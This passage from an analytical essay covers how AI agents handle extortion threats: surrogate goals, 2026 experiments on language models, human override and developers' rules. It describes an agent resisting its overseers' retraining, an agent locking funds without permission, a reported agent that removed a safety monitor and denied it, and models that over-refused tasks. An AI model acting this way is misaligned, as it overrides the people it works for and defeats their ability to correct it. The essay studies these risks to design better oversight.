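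One of their examples is a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 9 in a crash. One driver also has an option to concede that they would never choose alone but that gives the two drivers a larger total to share. If the drivers agree to use this option for some combinations of tokens and to share the gain, they improve every outcome while keeping the same incentives. An outcome that was a certain crash becomes a lottery worth −2 to each driver. The lottery still ends in a crash 5 times out of 12, so a safe Pareto improvement can reduce the harm of conflict without eliminating it.

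### Why a threatener might not switch

A threatener will target an agent's surrogate goal only if it believes the agent cares about that goal. Baumann notes that once the agent has adopted the goal, it has a reason to keep the change secret, since nobody can use the goal against it without knowing about the change. The agent should therefore announce the change before making it.

Proof is also difficult because people usually infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes the resulting dilemma. An agent that spends money preventing platinum spheres shows that it cares about them, but wastes the money. If it ignores the spheres until someone threatens to make one, threateners have little evidence that it cares. Baumann hopes developers can make an AI's goals visible in some other way, but current methods for verifying trained refusal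 are weak.

Threateners also know their own costs better than the firm does. One that already controls the machines it needs might be able to attack for 500 dollars, so it wouldn't burn 4,000 dollars instead. The firm could have its agent treat burning 500 dollars as equivalent to an outage, but this would help threateners whose attacks cost more. If the agent concedes 30% of the time, a threatener that has to spend 4,000 dollars on an attack loses 800 dollars per threat on average. If it could burn 500 dollars instead, it would gain 1,650 dollars.

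Some threateners won't switch to threatening the surrogate goal, whatever the incentive. A competitor that profits from the outage gains nothing by burning money instead. An automated script that threatens thousands of firms with the same attack won't adapt to one firm's surrogate goal. Others may threaten the original and surrogate goals at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as preventing larger and larger spheres, so that a threatener can raise the stakes harmlessly.

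The firm's own incentives are a more fundamental problem. Once refusal no longer leads to outages, the firm would prefer its agent to refuse more often. It might choose a more stubborn model at its next upgrade without intending to cheat anyone. If threateners expect this, they will go back to threatening outages.

DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might reassure the other side. The first is that the agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the arrangement. The second, stricter condition is that these demands also match what the agent would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. Suppose an agent demands 60% of a resource from everyone because it expects most of them to accept a harmless form of conflict, but would have demanded only 50% if it had expected them to refuse. It meets the first condition but not the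 second. Researchers don't yet know whether the second condition is necessary, and it would be hard to verify because it depends on what the agent would have done with different expectations.

There may also be several safe Pareto improvements, and the parties can disagree about which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a party can accept whichever one the other side prefers and often still benefit, since even the less favourable one usually avoids the worst conflict.

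### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published the first experiments with surrogate goals in language models. Each of their 101 scenarios included an ordinary threat and a threat by the same threatener to burn an equal amount of their own money. In the restaurant scenario, the fraudulent company threatens either to pay for damaging rumours or to burn that money. The researchers wanted the model to concede to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had originally conceded to the ordinary one.

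They tried four methods.

1. A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer threats to burn money with the answers it had given to ordinary threats. The researchers trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32.
3. A three-step procedure first asked the model whether the message threatened to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote it as an ordinary threat. A fresh session then answered the rewritten version.
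4. The last method used the same three steps, with a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

The fresh session matters because a model might be less likely to concede if its context shows that the threat is harmless. In the three-step procedure, the model that makes the decision sees only an ordinary threat.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the simple prompt was much worse. The fine-tuning experiments used only GPT-3.5. That model often refused to do the rewriting, so the three-step procedure produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Training GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

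A surrogate goal shouldn't affect the agent's behavior when nobody is threatening it. An agent with the goal of preventing money from being burned might, for example, waste resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers therefore wrote 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning but faced no extortion. Some were deliberately confusing, such as one in which a bush fire "threatens" a house full of cash.

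| Method | Match with the original responses to threats | Approximate change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, answer only | Much worse | More than 10 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The simple prompt also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, and it had inconsistent effects on how often they conceded to pointless ones. It lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard ability tests, mainly because the model more often refused to answer, but it didn't lower GPT-4's. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on these scores. The researchers prefer the three-step procedure overall because it had the fewest side effects.

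These results don't show how models naturally respond to threats, because the standard prompt told them always to give in to highly effective ones. One of its examples was a hacker who demands $10,000 from a company to keep customer data private. Without such instructions, some models might never have conceded, which would have made matching the two responses trivial. The models are also several generations old. Current models would probably follow the simple prompt much better, so the gap between the methods may have narrowed.

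The experiments also had no real threatener, so they couldn't show whether anyone would switch to threatening to burn money. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real agent could also call the police or strengthen the website's defences. It isn't obvious what the equivalent response to the harmless threat to burn money would be. If the agent strengthens the defences, it wastes the effort, but if it doesn't, the harmless threat may be more likely to succeed than the original threat.

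### Could flat refusal rule out something better?

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that hasty commitments could prevent this, either by making such an improvement impossible or by removing the other side's reason to agree to it. Timing could be especially important for surrogate goals, which arguably work only if the agent adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later protect it, has little reason to keep those demands moderate.

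Even a sensible safety rule could have this effect. If a developer forbade its AI to change its goals without human approval, and a war then left no humans to ask, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone, though a developer would have to trust the AI not to misuse the exception.

An AI that refuses to concede can still agree to make a conflict less harmful. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One insists on an equal share, and the other demands 80% and threatens to trigger a doomsday device otherwise. Each could add a clause to its policy saying that if their demands clash, it will try to take control without a doomsday device, provided the other has a similar clause. Neither would lower its demand, but the conflict would do less harm. A refusal policy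 that also forbids discussing what happens after a refusal would prevent such a deal.

Flat refusal is harder to combine with a surrogate goal. If the mail-order firm's agent never concedes to any threat, a threatener that has committed itself to threatening somebody gains nothing by choosing the harmless threat, to burn money, over the threat of an outage. If the agent instead refused every outage threat but conceded to 5% of threats to burn 4 thousand dollars, threatening an outage would cost this threatener 5 thousand dollars and threatening to burn money 4,300 on average. It should therefore choose the harmless threat, which would cost the firm an average of 500 dollars instead of 100 thousand.

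Neither threat would be profitable, so the firm wouldn't attract ordinary extortionists. The firm would have to exclude mass mailers, who could bluff and still profit from a 5% chance of payment. The agent could ignore any threat to burn money unless the threatener had already locked the $4,000 in a smart contract that would destroy the money if the agent refused. Nobody has tested such a policy, and it wouldn't help against a competitor that wants the outage or a script that can't change its threat.

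A developer that trains an agent to refuse all threats, including harmless ones, would rule out this policy until it retrained the agent. An irrevocable contract with the same rule would rule it out permanently. The developer could keep the option open by requiring strict refusal only for threats that would hurt the principal.

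## Human override and who bears the cost of refusal

The easier it is for someone to lift a refusal policy, the less it convinces a threatener. But people who deploy AI agents need to be able to stop and correct them, because agents make mistakes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes meaningful oversight as the ability to monitor agents in real time and override their actions when necessary. If the mail-order firm's manager can override the agent's refusal, the threatener can put pressure on the manager.

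A commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, so someone who wants others to believe it gains by removing the people who might relent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that this gives people a reason to hand decisions over to AI agents. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. It made retaliation more believable, but once something triggered it, people would have had little chance to call it off.

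Competition adds to the pressure to commit. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the assistants that commit fastest and most firmly will serve their principals best, possibly to the detriment of other people. It compares them to a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car so that an oncoming driver has to swerve.

### Stopping an agent and making it pay

Human override weakens deterrence only when it includes the power to make the agent pay or to raise its limits. Stopping the agent leaves the money where it is, just as a refusal does, so the firm can let every manager halt the agent immediately without making extortion easier.

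There are two exceptions. A threatener may demand that the firm switch off an agent, such as one that screens orders for stolen cards, in which case stopping the agent is the concession. An agent may also deter threats by retaliating, as Dead Hand was meant to, and a power to stop it weakens that deterrent. But mistaken retaliation can do enormous harm, so people have especially good reason to keep that power.

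People don't always use an override well. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. As *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recounts, the operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. A manager facing extortion would probably make the opposite mistake and override a refusal that should have stood.

An override can also come too late. *Regulating AI Agents* cautions that kill switches and rollbacks may not work on agents that take irreversible actions. Nobody can recall a ransom paid in cryptocurrency, so the firm should delay unusual payments, but an order to stop should always take effect immediately.

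There must still be some way to make the agent pay after it refuses, because it will sometimes mistake an honest creditor for an extortionist.

### Agents that bind themselves

When a principal binds its agent, the principal chooses which options to give up. An agent could also bind itself without permission. Suppose the mail-order firm's agent reads in early December that a gang is attacking similar firms, and moves the firm's $50,000 reserve into a wallet that stays locked until 2 January. The gang sees the lock and leaves the firm alone. On 20 December the warehouse floods, and the firm can't pay for repairs because its reserve is still locked.

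The best argument for letting an agent bind itself without asking its manager is speed. A binding has to be in place before the threatener commits itself, and the manager may be asleep. The manager might also have agreed if the agent had been able to ask.

But the agent may have misjudged the danger, and an irrevocable commitment prevents anyone from correcting the mistake. Threateners could also exploit the habit by planting a false report about a gang to get the agent to freeze the firm's money in its busiest week. This might cost them less than attacking the website.

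More seriously, an agent could treat its overseers as threateners. Suppose a developer says it will retrain an agent unless the agent stops cutting corners. The developer would rather not pay for retraining, and the agent may regard retraining as a harm. By the cost test, the message is then a threat, like a city's threat to sue over a parking fine. An agent that had bound itself to refuse all threats might resist the correction. A principal that writes the refusal policy can include an exception for oversight, which an agent writing its own policy might omit.

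The firm can get most of the benefit of speed by giving permission in advance. It could let the agent lock as much as $20,000 for up to a week, and require a person to approve anything larger or longer. The agent could then respond overnight to news of the gang, and a mistake would leave the firm unable to use part of its reserve for at most a week.

### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) would have forbidden the agent to lock the reserve on its own initiative. It required agents to work within an agreed scope, which set limits such as time, spending and tools, even if going beyond it seemed best for the user. Agents also needed explicit authorisation to modify themselves, acquire resources or create sub-agents, and they had to minimise irreversible side effects. Every scope included a shutdown timer, after which the agent had to stop until someone confirmed a new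 scope.

OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026. Mowshowitz reports that the new Spec requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag any disagreements. It also forbids them to get around a restriction by delegating, so an agent couldn't have another agent lock the money for it. Users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects. A principal can therefore probably authorise an irreversible commitment, but the agent shouldn't make one unasked.

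The Spec also affects how a principal can bind itself. Under the 2025 version, a later instruction replaced an earlier one from someone with the same authority. A manager who told the agent never to pay a ransom, "even if I ask you to", could cancel that instruction the next day. But instructions from the business that builds the agent outranked those of its users, and Mowshowitz considers this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. A firm that wants its refusal policy to withstand a frightened manager should therefore put the policy in the higher-ranking instructions and give managers only a user's authority.

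In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues write that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, even to prevent someone else from carrying out a far more dangerous bioweapons attack. They accept the harm this could allow because they want Claude to be predictable and reliable. The rule implies that Claude shouldn't bind itself in a way that would stop Anthropic from correcting it.

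Models don't always follow these rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. A week before the Spec came out, OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A firm that wants to prevent its agent from making irrevocable commitments should therefore also withhold the access the agent would need to make them.

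### Partial overrides

A firm can allow human override but restrict who can use it and how. Suppose the agent never pays on its own, but a manager who could release the money at once would do so for 60% of threats. The table uses illustrative inputs to give rough values of p, the chance of a concession, under different restrictions. With the mail-order figures, p has to be below 36% to deter a threatener that carries out its threats, and below 10% to deter a bluffer.

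| Who can release the money | p at first | p after the threatener adapts |
|---|---|---|
| One manager, at once | 60% | 60% |
| One manager, after a week's delay | 0% if the deadline is two days | 30% if the deadline is ten days |
| Three managers, who must all agree | 22% | Up to 60% |
| An outsider who decides only whether the demand is a genuine debt | 5% | 20% with forged documents |
| One manager, only if someone's life is in danger | 0% for an outage | 60% for a threat to life |

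A delay, like a time lock, works best when the threatener can't postpone the threat. If the harm would be as great later, the threatener can set a later deadline. The threatener could also start the outage at once and continue it until the firm pays, in which case the firm would suffer a week of damage before it could end the attack. The table halves p on the assumption that the extra time lets the firm make itself safe in half of all cases.

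If three managers would each give in to 60% of threats and they decided independently, all three would agree to pay about 22% of the time (0.6³). If the same message frightens them all, the chance of payment returns to 60%. Because every approver has to agree, the firm can't pay more often than its most reluctant approver would. One approver who gives in to only 5% of threats therefore protects the firm better than three who each give in to 60%. The threatener's best response is to threaten or bribe the reluctant approver. Requiring several approvers also slows honest corrections. If each can be reached 90% of the time, all three will be available only 73% of the time.

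*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes a way to commit by handing decisions to a trusted third party. A threatener may be unable to reach the third party, but it can still frighten the firm's manager, who will then plead with the third party to pay. The firm should therefore let the third party decide only whether the firm owes the money demanded, not whether an outage would be worse than paying. A larger threat then makes no difference, and the threatener has to forge a contract or an invoice. A third party that served a thousand firms would also see how one firm's payment attracts demands on the others, but anyone who corrupted it could extort all of them.

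Claude's hard constraints already work somewhat like this. Askell and colleagues specify that no business or user can unlock them. Only Anthropic could change them, so threatening a manager at a firm that uses Claude would not get them lifted.

If the manager can release the agent from its commitment only when lives are in danger, the commitment still deters threats of ordinary outages. A threatener can adapt by threatening the manager's family, as Parfit's robber did. An attack on a hospital's computers already endangers lives, but someone threatening a mail-order firm would have to commit a much more serious crime. If the threatener counts the added risk of prison as a $20,000 cost and has $1,000 in other costs, making the threat costs $21,000. Capping the payment allowed under a release at $15,000 would then leave the threatener with a loss even if the manager always paid. But many extortionists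 work from countries where they have little to fear from the police.

The new Model Spec contains a milder safeguard. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks the user first if the payee's bank details have changed. This would catch some extortion payments disguised as invoices. It wouldn't help if the threatener had already persuaded the user to pay.

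### When someone else suffers the harm

So far the firm that refused has also suffered the outage, but often the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that an agent can use commitments to shift risks or costs onto others, which lets it behave irresponsibly.

Suppose a thief copies 5,000 patients' records from a clinic and demands $10,000 not to publish them. Publication would cost the clinic $20,000 in lost business and each patient $500, or $2.5 million altogether. If paying always prevented publication, the clinic would lose less by refusing if a policy of refusal deterred more than half of all threats. For refusal to reduce the combined losses of the clinic and its patients, it would have to deter more than 99.6%. A clinic that considers only its own losses will therefore refuse far too readily.

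But paying also shifts harm onto other people, because it encourages thieves to attack other clinics, whose patients had no say either. Nobody can name those patients yet, but they matter as much as the ones whose records are already stolen. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example that a state refusing to negotiate with terrorists may sacrifice some lives to build a reputation that saves more. It adds that such questions are often as much about principle as about consequences.

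One way to judge a refusal policy is to ask whether patients would choose it before they knew whose records a thief would steal. Suppose each patient has a 5% chance a year of having their records stolen if clinics pay, and a 1% chance if clinics refuse. If thieves publish the records in 40% of cases even after payment, each patient has a 2% chance of publication when clinics pay and at most 1% when they refuse, so refusal is better for every patient. If thieves publish after only 10% of payments, the chance under paying falls to 0.5%, and paying is better, assuming thieves always publish when refused. A refusal policy can therefore be fair to the people it eventually harms, but only if it lowers their own risk beforehand.

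The patient whose records are about to appear online can still object. The harm to this patient is nearly certain, while the benefit to future patients is hard to measure. The clinic also has a duty to its own patients that it doesn't have to strangers, and it would be letting one of them suffer to show criminals that it won't pay. A defender of refusal can reply that the thief does the harm, and that the clinic's duty of care doesn't oblige it to fund crime. This reply is weaker if the clinic protected the records badly, or if the thief would have attacked regardless of the clinic's policy.

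### Consent, notice and compensation

Consent would answer much of the patient's objection, but it is hard to obtain. Customers can choose between shops with different policies, but someone arriving in an ambulance can't choose between hospitals, and a bystander has no contract with the shop or the hospital. A clause deep in the terms of service is poor evidence that anyone agreed. If each patient could choose, thieves could seek out clinics where many patients had asked the clinic to pay.

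Giving patients notice is easier. A clinic that publishes its refusal policy warns thieves and lets patients take the policy into account. After a theft, it should promptly tell patients that it won't pay, so they can change passwords and watch their bank accounts. If this halves each patient's loss, it also reduces the pressure on the clinic to give in.

Compensating patients is fair because the clinic benefits from deterrence, while its patients are harmed when deterrence fails. But a clinic that owed its patients $2.5 million after a refusal would have a much stronger reason to pay the $10,000 ransom. Clinics could avoid this by paying in advance into a fund that compensates patients without charging the clinic more for refusing. The people who run the fund should have no role in ransom decisions, since the fund would also save money if the clinic paid.

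*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests connecting agents to existing commitment devices, including escrow and assurance contracts. Escrow could hold the fund's money so that no clinic could withdraw it. Under an assurance contract, each clinic's refusal policy would take effect only once enough other clinics had joined. This would spare patients the risks of refusal while too few clinics had joined to deter anyone.

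Developers may owe compensation too. If a developer trains refusal into a model but lets deployers turn it off, the deployer makes the final choice. It seems fair for the developer to pay a larger share when only the developer can lift the refusal, because it has then made that choice for every clinic.

No fund can compensate a patient who dies, so the moral case for an exception is strongest when lives are at stake. A hospital could keep the exception secret to avoid attracting threats against patients' lives, but then it could not be honest with patients about its policy.
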